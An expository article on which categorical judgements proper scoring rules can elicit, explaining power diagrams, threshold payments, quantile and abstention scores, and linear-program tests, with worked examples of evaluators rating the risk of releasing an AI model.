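# Which categorical judgements proper scoring rules can elicit from experts and AI systems

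## Beliefs, scoring rules and categorical answers

A scoring rule is a payment, fixed in advance, that depends on what a respondent reports and on the outcome. It is usually designed to reward honest probabilities. For example, a meteorologist who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain should earn the most, on average, by reporting 30%. Machine-learning researchers use the same object with the sign reversed, as a loss that training minimises. Often, though, the person who pays (the principal) wants a category instead of a probability, such as a risk tier or a verdict on whether a system has reached some level of capability. The respondent may be a human expert or an AI system. Whether any payment can make the honest category the best-paid one depends on how the categories divide up the possible beliefs, and for some natural divisions no payment can.

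Suppose an evaluator has tested an AI model and must say whether some event, such as a break-in at a company with the model's help within the next year, is "low risk" or "high risk", where "high" means a probability above 10%. After a year, everyone can see whether the event happened, but the evaluator's belief still can't be observed. The principal must decide what to pay the evaluator given only the answer and the outcome.

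Rewarding an evaluator for being right can lead her to name the wrong tier. If "high" means a probability above 10%, an evaluator who puts the probability at 20% ought to answer "high". But if she earns one unit for "high" when the event happens and one unit for "low" when it does not, she expects 0.2 units from "high" and 0.8 from "low". "High" has the higher expected reward only above 50%, so anyone whose belief lies between 10% and 50% does best by naming the wrong tier. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2012) warns of the same mismatch when forecasters give a single number. He argues that comparisons between forecasters can badly mislead unless the scoring function suits the task, so the principal must either announce the scoring function beforehand or tell the forecaster which statistic to report.

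### Paying for a probability

Some definitions make the problem exact. An *outcome* is what the principal will eventually observe, here that the event happens or that it does not. A *belief* is the set of probabilities that the respondent assigns to the possible outcomes; with two outcomes a single number *p*, the probability of the event, describes it completely. A scoring rule S(*q*, *o*) gives the payment for report *q* when outcome *o* occurs. The *expected score* of a report is the average of its possible payments, weighted by the respondent's own probabilities:

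p × S(q, event) + (1 − p) × S(q, no event).

Frongillo and Kash (2012) give the standard definitions in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. A scoring rule is *proper* if, for every belief *p*, no report has a higher expected score under *p* than *p* does. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score.

The usual example is the quadratic score, which Healy and Kagel, in slides on how experimenters elicit beliefs, credit to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write *o* = 1 if the event happens and *o* = 0 if it does not, and pay 1 − (*o* − *q*)². (Forecasters usually quote the Brier score as the squared error alone, so that lower is better.) For a respondent with belief *p*, the expected payment for reporting *q* works out as

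1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report *q* appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. At a belief of 20%, the expected payment is 0.84 for an honest report, 0.8175 for a report of 5%, and 0.75 for a report of 50%.

A small change to the formula can mean that honest reports no longer maximise expected payment. Suppose the principal drops the square and pays 1 − |*o* − *q*|, which also rewards reports closer to the outcome. A respondent whose belief is 20% then has an expected payment of 0.68 from reporting honestly and 0.80 from reporting zero. Any respondent who thinks the event less likely than not maximises their expected payment by reporting zero.

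All of this assumes that the respondent maximises expected payment. Chambers, Healy and Lambert write in *Dual Scoring* that economists understand a proper scoring rule as an incentive device for rational, risk-neutral people. Respondents who are risk-averse, or who care what the principal will do with the answer, need a separate analysis.

### Paying for a category

One payment rule that works for the two risk tiers pays zero for "low", whether or not the event happens. For "high", it pays 0.9 if the event happens and minus 0.1 if it does not. The expected payment for "high" is then 0.9*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.1, which is positive exactly when the belief *p* exceeds 10%.

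| Answer | Event happens | No event | Expected at 5% | Expected at 10% | Expected at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "High" | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who thinks the event 5% likely loses 0.05 on average by raising the alarm, and one who thinks it 20% likely gives up 0.10 on average by staying silent. If the principal doesn't want to impose fines, she can add 0.1 to every entry without changing how the answers compare. The evaluator then chooses between ten cents for certain and a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. The ticket has the higher expected payoff for anyone who thinks the event more than 10% likely.

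The principal could also have asked for the probability, paid by the Brier score, and worked out the tier herself. Frongillo and Kash question whether this is necessary, because a principal with one decision to make needs only the information that bears on it, and a full probability distribution can be a lot to ask for. The two payments also differ in how much they penalise a report that puts the event in the wrong tier. An evaluator who believes the probability is 11% but reports 9%, which moves the event into the lower tier, loses 0.0004 in expected payment under the Brier score. Under the two-tier payment, which has the same spread of one unit between its best and worst result, she loses 0.01, or 25 times as much. However, the two-tier payment gives her no reason to work out whether her belief is 20% or 60%.

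The example is a case of a *categorical property*, a rule that assigns each belief one of finitely many answers, or several answers at a tie. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) likens such a property to a multiple-choice question. The *cell* of an answer is the set of all beliefs for which that answer is right. In the example, the cell of "low" runs from 0 to 10% and the cell of "high" from 10% to 100%. The right answer changes at 10%, which is called the *threshold*. A scoring rule *elicits* a property if, at every belief, the answers with the highest expected payment are exactly the right answers. A property is *elicitable* if some scoring rule elicits it.

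Both cells include 10% itself, although the principal said that "high" means *above* 10%. Her wording makes "low" the only right answer at exactly 10%, but no payments can make it the only best answer there. The expected payment for "high" minus the expected payment for "low" is a straight line in *p*, because an expectation weights fixed amounts of money by probabilities. This line must be above zero at every belief over 10% and below zero at every belief under 10%. Because the line is continuous, it equals zero at 10%, so both answers have the same expected payment. The definition of a property therefore has to allow two right answers at that belief.

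Frongillo and Kash prove a general version of this, which rules out tie-breaking as a way to force a single answer. Rounding a number down to the nearest integer fails for the same reason. The principal loses little by allowing ties. Frongillo and Kash also show that an elicitable property has a single right answer at almost every belief (the ties fill no volume), provided that no answer's cell lies wholly inside another's. If one does, the principal can drop the answer with the inner cell, since the other answer is right whenever that one is.

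### Honest answers that nothing rewards

Suppose the principal pays the evaluator a flat fee of 100 for either answer. Answering honestly is then optimal, but so is answering "low" every time or tossing a coin. Frongillo and Kash say that such a payment *weakly elicits* the property, meaning that every right answer maximizes the evaluator's expected payment, but wrong answers may maximize it too. The same distinction separates strictly proper from proper scoring rules for probabilities.

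A flat fee weakly elicits every property, including those that no payment can strictly elicit. A guarantee that respondents "cannot gain by lying" is therefore of little use until one knows whether they would lose by it. A flat fee doesn't make people lie, and many salaried experts tell the truth for reasons unrelated to the scoring rule. But Healy and Kagel note that answers given without incentives are noisier and more often defaults such as 50%.

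Weak elicitation can also be less obvious. For example, a payment rule for three tiers, "low", "moderate" and "high", might treat "moderate" and "high" identically. A respondent never loses by answering honestly under this rule, but it only separates "low" from the other two tiers and cannot distinguish "moderate" from "high".

The two-tier payment can also be applied to reported probabilities, with the principal converting the evaluator's report to a tier and paying from the table. This rule is proper for probabilities but not strictly proper, since reports of 20% and 60% earn the same payment. It still elicits the tier, which is exactly what the principal wants. Frongillo and Kash accordingly describe a property as a refinement of strictness, in that it specifies which misreports must lower the expected payment and which need not.

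### Three meanings of "category"

People use the same words for three different requests, and each calls for its own payment.

The risk tiers are categories of *belief* about how likely the event is, so a single outcome cannot show that the evaluator chose the wrong tier. If the evaluator's 20% is well founded, "high risk" is the right call, even though the event does not occur in four cases out of five.

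When the categories are *outcomes*, the answer is a prediction of which one will happen. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) uses the example of weather, where the outcomes are sun, rain and snow and the property is the most probable outcome (the mode). Rewarding a right answer, which failed for the risk tiers, works here. The payment is one unit if the named outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so the expected payment for naming an outcome is its probability. Someone who gives sun 40%, rain 35% and snow 25% should say "sun", even though she thinks it will probably not be sunny. If all three seem equally likely, any of them is a right answer.

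The remaining sense is a choice of *action*. Frongillo and Kash ask why a principal who must decide whether to carry an umbrella should demand a whole distribution of tomorrow's rainfall, when she could ask whether to carry one. Suppose carrying the umbrella costs her 1 and getting soaked costs her 10. If *p* is now the probability of rain, leaving the umbrella at home costs 10*p* on average, so it is worth taking when rain is more than 10% likely. To get honest advice, the principal can charge the adviser these costs. She can also pay the adviser 10 whenever it rains, regardless of the advice, without changing the incentives, because the adviser cannot influence that bonus. "Leave it" then pays 0 whether or not it rains, and "take it" pays 9 if it rains and minus 1 if it stays dry. These are the amounts in the table above, multiplied by ten.

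So a threshold of 10% can come straight out of the costs of two mistakes, and a principal who can state those costs has already designed her payment, so long as the advice does not itself alter the outcome. (Umbrellas do not affect the rain. A verdict that halts the release of an AI model may well affect whether a break-in follows.)

The same belief can call for a different answer in each sense. At a 20% chance of rain, the tier is "high" and the predicted outcome is "dry". The advice is to take the umbrella if a soaking counts as a loss of 10, but to leave it if the loss is only 4, because the threshold is then 25%. An evaluator who writes "unlikely to cause harm" and a colleague who writes "high risk" about the same model may hold the same belief. No payment can suit a questionnaire that leaves unclear which sense is meant.

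### From summary statistics to multiple-choice questions

Work on paying for less than a full distribution began with single numbers. Frongillo and Kash trace it to Leonard Savage, who in 1971 considered how to elicit the expected value of an uncertain quantity. Kent Osband took up summary statistics in his 1985 *Providing Incentives for Better Cost Forecasting*, and in the same year he and Stefan Reichelstein made the theory of expected values rigorous. Osband, and then Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham in 2008, were perhaps the first to ask in general which functions of a belief a scoring rule can elicit. Lambert and Shoham turned to multiple-choice questions in 2009, with online questionnaires in mind. Their abstract, in ACM Electronic Commerce's *Accepted Papers with Abstracts* (2009), describes a respondent who must pick exactly one answer about a future event and a principal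 who will eventually see the true outcome. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for a truth-inducing payment to exist, and gave special attention to answers that have an order, as risk tiers do. The cells must form a power diagram, a particular way of dividing space around chosen points.

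## The condition a set of categories must meet

Power diagrams arise because an expected payment is an average of fixed amounts of money, weighted by probabilities. Suppose that releasing an AI model can lead to no harm, moderate harm or severe harm, and an evaluator must sort her belief into one of several categories. Her belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome, and the centre represents a belief that gives each outcome a probability of one third. With two outcomes the triangle becomes a line from 0 to 1, and with four it becomes a solid with four corners.

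### Expected payments as planes

An answer *r* has a payment S(*r*, *o*) for each outcome *o*. Its expected payment, plotted as a height above the triangle, is a flat plane determined by its heights above the three corners, which are the three payments. A respondent who maximises expected payment picks the answer whose plane is highest above her belief, so an answer's cell is the part of the triangle where its plane is highest. The highest parts of the planes form a bowl made of flat panels, and the edges of these panels, seen from above, are the boundaries between the cells. Frongillo and Kash base their proof of the theorem on this correspondence.

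Every cell is therefore *convex*, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the evaluator cannot decide which of two colleagues to believe, and "medium risk" is a best answer under either colleague's belief. If she trusts them equally, her belief lies halfway between theirs, and each answer's expected payment is halfway between its values under their two beliefs. "Medium risk" pays at least as much in expectation as any other answer under both colleagues' beliefs, so it also does under hers. The same argument works for any other split of her trust. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, credit Osband's 1985 work with the corresponding result for numbers, that if some score elicits a number such as the mean, the beliefs that share one value of it form a convex set.

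The boundaries are also flat. Two answers tie where their planes have equal height, and two planes that cross meet along a straight line. Each cell in the triangle is therefore a polygon. With more outcomes, each cell is a polyhedron, the region that satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities.

Finally, boundaries that meet must agree with one another. Write D(A, B) for the expected payment of answer A minus that of answer B. Whatever the payments are,

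D(A, B) + D(B, C) = D(A, C).

If A ties with B and B ties with C at some belief, then A must also tie with C at that belief. So where two of the three boundaries cross, the third passes through the same point.

The equation also restricts the amounts of money. The boundary between A and B determines where D(A, B) is zero and on which side it is positive, but not how steeply it rises. Where three cells meet, the three slopes must satisfy the equation, so choosing one determines the other two. Suitable slopes always exist at such a point if each cell's angle there is below 180 degrees. Larger divisions have several of these points, and a boundary that joins two of them must have the same slope at both ends. Working out the slopes point by point around a closed loop must therefore lead back to the starting slope. Some divisions into convex polygons fail this requirement, so convex cells with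 straight boundaries are necessary but not sufficient.

### Sites, weights and the theorem

The definition of a power diagram captures all of these requirements at once. It starts from a list of points, which geometers call *sites*, one for each answer. Each site also has a number, its *weight*. A point *p* belongs to the cell of the site *s*, with weight *w*, for which

|p − s|² − w

is smallest. Here |p − s|² is the squared distance between the two points. A point at which several sites tie belongs to all of their cells.

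If all the weights are equal, each point is assigned to its nearest site, which gives a *Voronoi diagram*, like a map that assigns each house to the closest post office. Raising one site's weight enlarges its cell by moving the boundaries outwards, parallel to where they were. If the weights differ enough, a site can lie outside its own cell or have no cell.

The theorem is that a categorical property is elicitable if and only if its cells form a power diagram. Frongillo and Kash prove it with a short piece of algebra that also converts payments into sites and back. Expand the squared distance:

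|p − s|² − w = |p|² − 2 s·p + |s|² − w.

The product s·p means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, and |s|² is short for s·s. The term |p|² is the same for every site, so it has no effect on which site has the smallest total. The cell of a site therefore contains the beliefs at which

2 s·p + w − |s|²

is at least as large as for any other site. This expression is a flat plane over the space of beliefs, just like an expected payment.

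Suppose, then, that the cells form a power diagram, and give each site one coordinate per outcome. When a respondent gives the answer with site *s* and outcome *o* occurs, pay her

2 s(o) + w − |s|²,

where s(*o*) is the site's coordinate for that outcome. Under belief *p*, the average of 2s(*o*) is 2s·p, and the other terms do not depend on the outcome. Her expected payment is the expression above, so the best-paid answers are the ones whose cells contain her belief.

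Conversely, suppose that some payment rule elicits the property. If each answer's site is at half its payments, so that s(*o*) = S(*r*, *o*)/2, and its weight is |s|², the last two terms of the expression cancel. This leaves 2s·p, the answer's expected payment. An answer therefore has the highest expected payment exactly at the beliefs where its site has the smallest weighted distance, so the cells form a power diagram.

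The two risk tiers with a 10% threshold provide a check. Each pair below lists the value for the event first. "Low" pays (0, 0) and "high" pays (0.9, −0.1). The site of "low" is (0, 0), with weight 0, and the site of "high" is (0.45, −0.05), with weight 0.205. An evaluator who thinks the event is 20% likely has the belief (0.2, 0.8). Her squared distance is 0.68 from the "low" site and 0.785 from the "high" site. Subtracting the weights leaves 0.68 for "low" and 0.58 for "high". The difference of 0.10 is also how much more she expects to gain by choosing "high" than "low". At the threshold, where the belief is (0.1, 0.9), the squared distance minus the weight is 0.82 for both tiers.

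Lambert and Shoham (2009), in *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, established the theorem for beliefs about future events. Frongillo and Kash call their version a straightforward generalisation. It also covers private information that is not a probability, such as how much a bidder values each item on sale. They describe the result as essentially a restatement of geometric work that Franz Aurenhammer published in 1987. Frongillo and Witkowski, in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, prove that the same diagrams arise when a principal never sees the outcome and has to score respondents against each other.

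Some papers, including *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, state the condition in terms of Voronoi diagrams rather than power diagrams. The two versions are equivalent. Moving a site perpendicular to the plane that contains the beliefs adds the same amount to its squared distance from every belief, which has the same effect as lowering its weight. A power diagram is therefore a flat slice through a Voronoi diagram with one more dimension.

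Categories are harder to elicit than numbers. Lambert compares the two cases in the abstract of a later paper, presented at Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*. For a statistic that varies continuously, payments with strict incentives exist if and only if the beliefs that share each value form a convex set. For a statistic with finitely many values, these sets must form a power diagram, which the abstract calls "a stronger condition than convexity".

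Categories differ from continuous statistics because they can meet at corners, where slopes have to add up. A belief has only one value of a continuous statistic such as the mean, so the flat sets of beliefs that belong to different values never touch. Steinwart and colleagues found a serious error in Lambert's 2012 proof for continuous statistics, which occurs when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and they proved a more general version by a different method. The theorem about categories does not depend on Lambert's proof, since it needs only the algebra above.

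### Divisions that pass

With two outcomes, a belief is a single probability and a convex cell is an interval. Any division of the range from 0 to 1 into intervals is elicitable. The principal pays zero for the lowest tier. For a higher tier, she adds up the two-tier payments for every threshold *t* below it, with *t* in place of 10%. Each of these pays 1 − *t* if the event happens and −*t* if it does not. A respondent with belief *p* expects *p* − *t* from each, which is positive when *t* is below *p* and negative when it is above, so she does best by choosing the tier that contains *p*.

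For thresholds of 10% and 40%, this pays 0 for "low" whether or not the event happens. "Moderate" pays 0.9 if it happens and −0.1 if it doesn't, and "high" pays 1.5 or −0.5. At a belief of 20%, the expected payments are 0, 0.10 and −0.10 respectively, so "moderate" is best. The principal could also multiply the amounts at any step by a positive number without moving the threshold.

Even on a line, some sets of categories need the weights in the definition. Suppose the thresholds are 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%, and the sites have no weights. Every boundary must then lie midway between two sites. The site for the tier from 10% to 20% lies inside that tier, so the next site, its mirror image across the 20% boundary, lies below 30%. The site for the tier from 80% to 90% would have to be the mirror image of that one across the 80% boundary, but this image lies above 130%, outside the tier. Sites with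 different weights can produce all four thresholds.

With three outcomes, a set of categories can fail the condition in more ways, but several natural questions still meet it. One is which outcome is most likely, the question in the weather example. If there is a site at each corner of the triangle and the weights are equal, the boundaries run from the centre to the midpoints of the sides. Converting the sites to payments gives 1 for naming the outcome that occurs and minus 1 for naming another. These payments create the same incentives as the payment in the weather example.

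If the outcomes have an order, the principal may prefer to ask for the category that contains the median, which is where the accumulated probability, counting up from the mildest category, reaches one half. The right answer is "none" if the probability of no harm is at least one half, "severe" if the probability of severe harm is at least one half, and "moderate" if neither probability is above one half. The boundaries between these answers cut off the "none" and "severe" corners of the triangle. They meet on the side that joins those corners, at the belief that gives "none" and "severe" one half each, where all three answers are right.

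The payment for this question charges the respondent one unit for every step between her answer and the outcome. Moving her answer up one step saves a unit if the outcome lies higher and costs a unit otherwise, so the move is worthwhile only if the higher categories have a combined probability above one half. A payment based on absolute error works the same way. It led a respondent with a belief of 20% to report zero because zero is the median of a yes-or-no outcome when the event is less likely than not.

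Steinwart and colleagues give the general tool, the *pinball function*, which elicits any *quantile* by penalizing errors in the two directions at different rates. (The median is the 50% quantile.) A principal who worries about bad cases can ask for the category that contains the 90th percentile. She sets a penalty of nine units per step when the outcome is worse than the answer and one unit per step when it is milder. Raising the answer by one category then lowers the expected penalty if the categories above the current answer have a combined probability of more than 10%.

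The median ignores how much worse severe harm is than moderate harm. To take this into account, the principal can assign a loss of 0 to no harm, 1 to moderate harm and 10 to severe harm, and sort beliefs by their expected loss,

L = p(moderate) + 10 × p(severe).

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 2, with "low" below 0.5, "medium" between them and "high" above 2. The boundaries are parallel lines, so they never meet and their slopes don't have to be reconciled. The payments follow the same steps as on the line, except that each threshold *t* now adds the actual loss minus *t*.

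| Answer | No harm (loss 0) | Moderate harm (loss 1) | Severe harm (loss 10) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Medium" | −0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | L − 0.5 |
| "High" | −2.5 | −0.5 | 17.5 | 2L − 2.5 |

An evaluator who assigns probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% to the three outcomes has an expected loss of 0.65. Her expected score is 0.15 for reporting "medium", 0 for "low" and −1.2 for "high". Very different beliefs can fall in the same tier. For example, a 60% chance of moderate harm with no chance of severe harm has an expected loss of 0.6, and so does a 6% chance of severe harm with no chance of moderate harm.

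The same belief can lead to a different answer to each of the three questions. Someone who assigns the outcomes probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% should name "none" as the most likely outcome and "moderate" as the category containing the median. Her expected loss is 2.85, so her tier is "high".

### Testing a proposed division

A principal can first check whether her categories are convex. If an answer is right for two beliefs but not for some mixture of them, no payment will elicit the categories. If she finds no such case, she still has to check whether the boundaries between categories fit together.

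Aurenhammer's criterion, which Frongillo and Kash adapt to a limited space of beliefs, determines whether cells with flat boundaries form a power diagram. They do if and only if one can place a site for each cell so that, for any two cells that share a boundary, the line from the first cell's site to the second's is perpendicular to that boundary and points from the first cell towards the second. Suitable weights then always exist. With three outcomes and a handful of categories, one can try to place the sites with a ruler.

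For larger problems, a computer can search for the sites. In *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, Steffen Borgwardt and Rafael Frongillo express the search as a *linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve. The user supplies two kinds of input:

- for each cell, a list of its neighbours, meaning the cells with which it shares a whole piece of boundary and not just a corner;
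- for each neighbour, the linear inequality a·p ≤ c that holds on the cell's own side of the boundary.

The unknowns are a site s and a number g for each cell, and a multiplier λ for each entry in the lists of neighbours. (The number g is half of |s|² − w, so it stands in for the weight.) For a cell *i* with neighbour *j*, the program requires that

λ a = s(j) − s(i),  λ c = g(j) − g(i),  λ ≥ 1.

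The multiplier λ is the slope from the discussion of meeting points, which determines how quickly the advantage of one answer over the other grows with distance from the boundary. If λ could be zero, the program would allow a useless solution in which all the sites coincide. Requiring λ to be at least 1, rather than just positive, excludes no real solution, because all the sites and numbers can be scaled up together.

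If the program has a solution, the cells form a power diagram. The solution also contains a payment rule, since paying the site's coordinate for the outcome, minus g, elicits the categories. If there is no solution, no payment rule can do so. (Borgwardt and Frongillo print the first equation with the two sites the other way round. Whether a solution exists does not depend on this, but anyone who uses their version to build payments has to reverse the sign of every site.)

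In the example of the tiers of expected loss, the probabilities of moderate and severe harm fully describe a belief, because the probability of no harm follows from them. The boundary between "low" and "medium" has a = (1, 10) and c = 0.5. The boundary between "medium" and "high" has the same a and c = 2, and "low" and "high" are not neighbours.

If every λ is 1 and "low" has the site (0, 0) with g = 0, the equations give "medium" the site (1, 10) with g = 0.5 and "high" the site (2, 20) with g = 2.5. "High" then scores 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 if severe harm occurs. It scores −2.5 if no harm occurs, because that outcome has no coordinate of its own. Both values match the table, as do the other entries.

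This example has 13 unknowns. In general, *k* cells in *d* dimensions with *b* entries in the lists of neighbours give *kd* + *k* + *b* unknowns. Borgwardt and Frongillo prove that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, counting the digits of its numbers. An older algorithm by Aurenhammer runs in time proportional to the number of boundary pieces, but it needs a complete record of which faces, edges and corners touch. Frongillo and Kash recommend it only for *simple* divisions, where no more cells meet at any point than the dimension requires (three, in a plane).

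The test still works even though beliefs fill only a triangle and not the whole plane. Two cells whose common boundary would lie outside the triangle do not count as neighbours inside it, so the program never compares them directly. Borgwardt and Frongillo draw a case with sun, rain and snow in which the cell for sun would border both others on the full plane but borders only rain within the triangle.

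They prove that leaving out such a comparison cannot produce a false positive. Any solution defines a power diagram on the whole plane. Within the triangle, the points in each of its cells satisfy every inequality that defines the corresponding proposed cell, and perhaps others, so that part of the cell lies inside the proposed one. Both sets of cells fill the triangle without overlapping, so they must be identical there.

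Suppose a principal has decided how the payment for each answer varies with the outcome, but can still add a flat fee or bonus to each answer. For any two answers A and B, take a belief at which A is right and another at which B is right. Moving from the first belief to the second must raise the expected payment for B by at least as much as that for A, because A must pay at least as much as B at the first belief, and B at least as much as A at the second. The flat amounts are the same at both beliefs, so they cancel. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that this condition, *weak monotonicity*, is also sufficient for suitable flat amounts to exist, and Frongillo and Kash rederive the result from power diagrams.

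Preparing the inputs can be harder than running the program. Categories defined only in words need translating into inequalities about probabilities. Some have curved boundaries and fail before the program starts. Borgwardt and Frongillo add that a list of a cell's corners is a poor substitute for its inequalities, because there is generally no efficient way to convert one into the other. They expect expert knowledge to resolve such difficulties in many applications, but they don't offer a general method.

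## Categories that cannot be elicited, and what to ask instead

Many sensible-looking categories fail the power-diagram condition. The reason a category fails usually determines how the principal can repair the question. In these examples, the evaluator again assigns probabilities to no harm, moderate harm and severe harm.

### Categories joined by "or"

Suppose a policy has two tiers. "High" means a probability above 10% for severe harm or above 30% for moderate harm, and everything else is "low". An evaluator who gives severe harm 12% and moderate harm 0% should answer "high". So should a colleague who gives severe harm 0% and moderate harm 40%. A third evaluator trusts them equally and averages their probabilities. She gets 6% for severe harm and 20% for moderate harm, so she should answer "low".

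The cell of "high" is L-shaped, so it is not convex, and no payment makes all three answers optimal.

Replacing "or" with "and" moves the problem to the other tier. A 40% chance of severe harm alone would then be "low", and so would an 80% chance of moderate harm alone. But an even mixture of the two, with a 20% chance of severe harm and a 40% chance of moderate harm, would be "high".

With only two answers, both cells are convex only if a single straight line separates them. A principal who insists on one question with two tiers must therefore trade the two harms off at a fixed rate. She could define "high" as

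3 × p(severe) + p(moderate) > 30%.

This keeps each original threshold when the other harm has probability zero. It is elicitable because it is a tier of expected loss, with losses of 0, 1 and 3. It also classifies the third evaluator as "high", since her total is 38%. The principal has to decide whether two lesser worries should add up in this way.

The question "Are you confident or unsure?" has the same defect. If "confident" means giving some outcome a probability above 80%, then someone certain of no harm is confident, and so is someone certain of severe harm. But someone halfway between them, who gives each of those outcomes a 50% probability, is unsure. Confident beliefs lie in three separate corners of the triangle.

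The question works if confident respondents must also name the outcome. Each corner then has its own answer, and "unsure" covers the convex region in the middle. The principal pays nothing for "unsure", pays 0.2 for naming the outcome that occurs and charges 0.8 for naming another. The expected payment for naming an outcome with probability *p* is *p* − 0.8, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. Scores that let language models abstain use the same design.

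### Categories joined by "otherwise"

Policies can also sort cases with a flowchart. Suppose the answer is "high" if the probability of severe harm is above 10%; if not, "medium" if the probability of moderate harm is above 30%; and otherwise "low". The set of probability distributions that leads to each answer is convex and has straight boundaries, but no proper scoring rule elicits the answer.

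Write *m* and *s* for the probabilities of moderate and severe harm. "High" and "low" must tie along part of the line *s* = 10%, and so must "high" and "medium". An expected advantage is a flat plane, so if it is zero along part of a line it depends only on the distance from that line:

D(high, low) = a(s − 0.1),  D(high, medium) = b(s − 0.1),

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. Subtracting the second from the first gives

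D(medium, low) = (a − b)(s − 0.1).

The expected advantage of "medium" over "low" does not depend on the probability of moderate harm. If two evaluators both give severe harm 5%, but one gives moderate harm 20% and the other 40%, the first should answer "low" and the second "medium". Yet "medium" has the same expected advantage over "low" for both of them. Under these payments, the boundary between "medium" and "low" must run parallel to the edge of "high", but the policy requires it to meet that edge at an angle.

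The sites of the power diagram lead to the same contradiction, because the line between two neighbouring sites must be perpendicular to their shared boundary. With *m* on the horizontal axis and *s* on the vertical, the sites of "medium" and "low" must both lie directly below the site of "high", but they must also lie side by side because the boundary between them is vertical.

A principal can approximate the flowchart with slightly different payments. "Low" pays zero, and "high" pays 0.9 if severe harm occurs and minus 0.1 otherwise. "Medium" pays 0.07 if moderate harm occurs and minus 0.03 otherwise, which is a tenth of the usual payment for a 30% threshold. The boundaries with "low" are exactly where the policy puts them, but the probability of severe harm above which the evaluator prefers "high" to "medium" rises with the probability of moderate harm. At a 50% chance of moderate harm,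 it is 12% rather than the policy's 10%.

Reducing the payment for "medium" from a tenth to a hundredth lowers that figure to 10.2%. But an evaluator who assigns a 40% probability to moderate harm and 5% to severe harm then loses only 0.001 on average by answering "low" instead of "medium". Bringing the payments closer to the policy shrinks the difference in expected payment between the two lower tiers.

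### Curved boundaries

A principal may want to know how uncertain the evaluator is, perhaps to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. One measure is the variance of the loss, the expected squared difference between the actual and expected loss. In this example, the three outcomes have losses of 0, 1 and 10, and a variance above 4 counts as "high".

If one person is certain of no harm and another is certain of severe harm, the variance of the loss is zero under each person's beliefs. An even mixture of those beliefs has an expected loss of 5 and a variance of 25, so "low variance" is correct for both people's beliefs but not for the mixture.

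The same thing happens with less extreme beliefs. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that no score elicits the variance as a number if the permitted beliefs include two with equal variances and different means, together with a mixture of them. The variance of an even mixture is the variance they share plus a quarter of the squared difference between their means, so it can be above the cut-off even when the shared variance is just below it.

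The formula for the variance shows why the boundary curves:

m + 100s − (m + 10s)².

The last term contains squares and products of probabilities. An expected payment based on one outcome never does.

### "Every outcome that could happen"

Suppose the principal asks the evaluator to list every outcome with a probability above zero. If the evaluator gives severe harm no chance but thinks "none" and "moderate" are possible, she should list only those two. If she gives severe harm even a 0.1% chance, she should list all three.

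Listing all three must have the highest expected payment however small that 0.1% becomes, as long as it stays above zero. Expected payments change continuously with the probability, so when it reaches zero, listing all three still pays at least as well as any other answer.

For the two risk tiers, continuity only created a tie at exactly 10%. Here it means that no answer ever has a higher expected score than "all three", whatever the respondent believes, because every belief has others arbitrarily close to it that rule nothing out. A respondent could therefore list all three without learning anything about the case and still expect to score as well as anyone else.

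Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) met this problem in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* when they designed payments for online workers who label images. Workers can give more information by listing options than by choosing one. If one worker thinks an animal is a cheetah or a leopard and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar, their single choices might be "leopard" and "jaguar", but only "cheetah" is on both lists. The principal checks the workers on some questions whose answers she already knows.

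No payment rule makes workers list exactly the options they consider possible, even when there are only two options. Suppose naming one option pays 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and naming both pays 0.99. A worker who is certain earns more by naming one. A worker who is 99.5% sure considers both possible, so she should name both, but naming only the likelier one pays her 0.995 on average. The payment for naming both must be below 1 so that a certain worker earns more by naming one, and however close to 1 it is, some workers who are nearly certain will earn more by leaving out an option they consider possible.

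Shah and colleagues make the question elicitable by restricting the permitted beliefs. They assume that a worker gives each option either zero probability or a probability above a known level ρ, and they cite psychological research on how coarsely people distinguish quantities. The worker is paid nothing if the list omits the correct option. Otherwise, the full payment is multiplied by 1 − ρ for each incorrect option on the list. With ρ at 10% and a full payment of 1, a list that includes the correct option pays 1 if it has one option, 0.90 if it has two and 0.81 if it has three.

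| Belief (none, moderate, severe) | Lists "none" | Lists "none" and "moderate" | Lists all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.70 | **0.90** | 0.81 |
| 65%, 20%, 15% | 0.65 | 0.765 | **0.81** |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.80 | **0.855** | 0.81 |

The first two evaluators fit the assumption, and each gets the highest expected payment by reporting the honest list. Ruling out probabilities between zero and 10% opens a gap between the cells, and the boundaries the payments require can run through that gap.

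The third evaluator has a belief in the gap, and her best list leaves out severe harm. Shah and colleagues show that such respondents add options in order of probability, for as long as the next option makes up more than a fraction ρ of the list's total probability. This may be harmless for image labels, but in a risk assessment the unlikely outcome left off the list may be the one the principal most wanted to hear about. Lowering ρ to 1% would keep that outcome on the list, but adding an impossible outcome would then reduce the payment by only 1%.

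An explicit threshold avoids the assumption. Shah and colleagues also consider asking for every option with a probability above a stated level σ. The worker gains 1 if the correct option is on her list and loses σ for each option she lists, so adding an option with probability *p* changes her expected score by *p* − σ. This rule elicits her true list for every belief except those where some probability equals σ. "Every outcome with a probability above 1%" is therefore a usable substitute for "every outcome that could happen".

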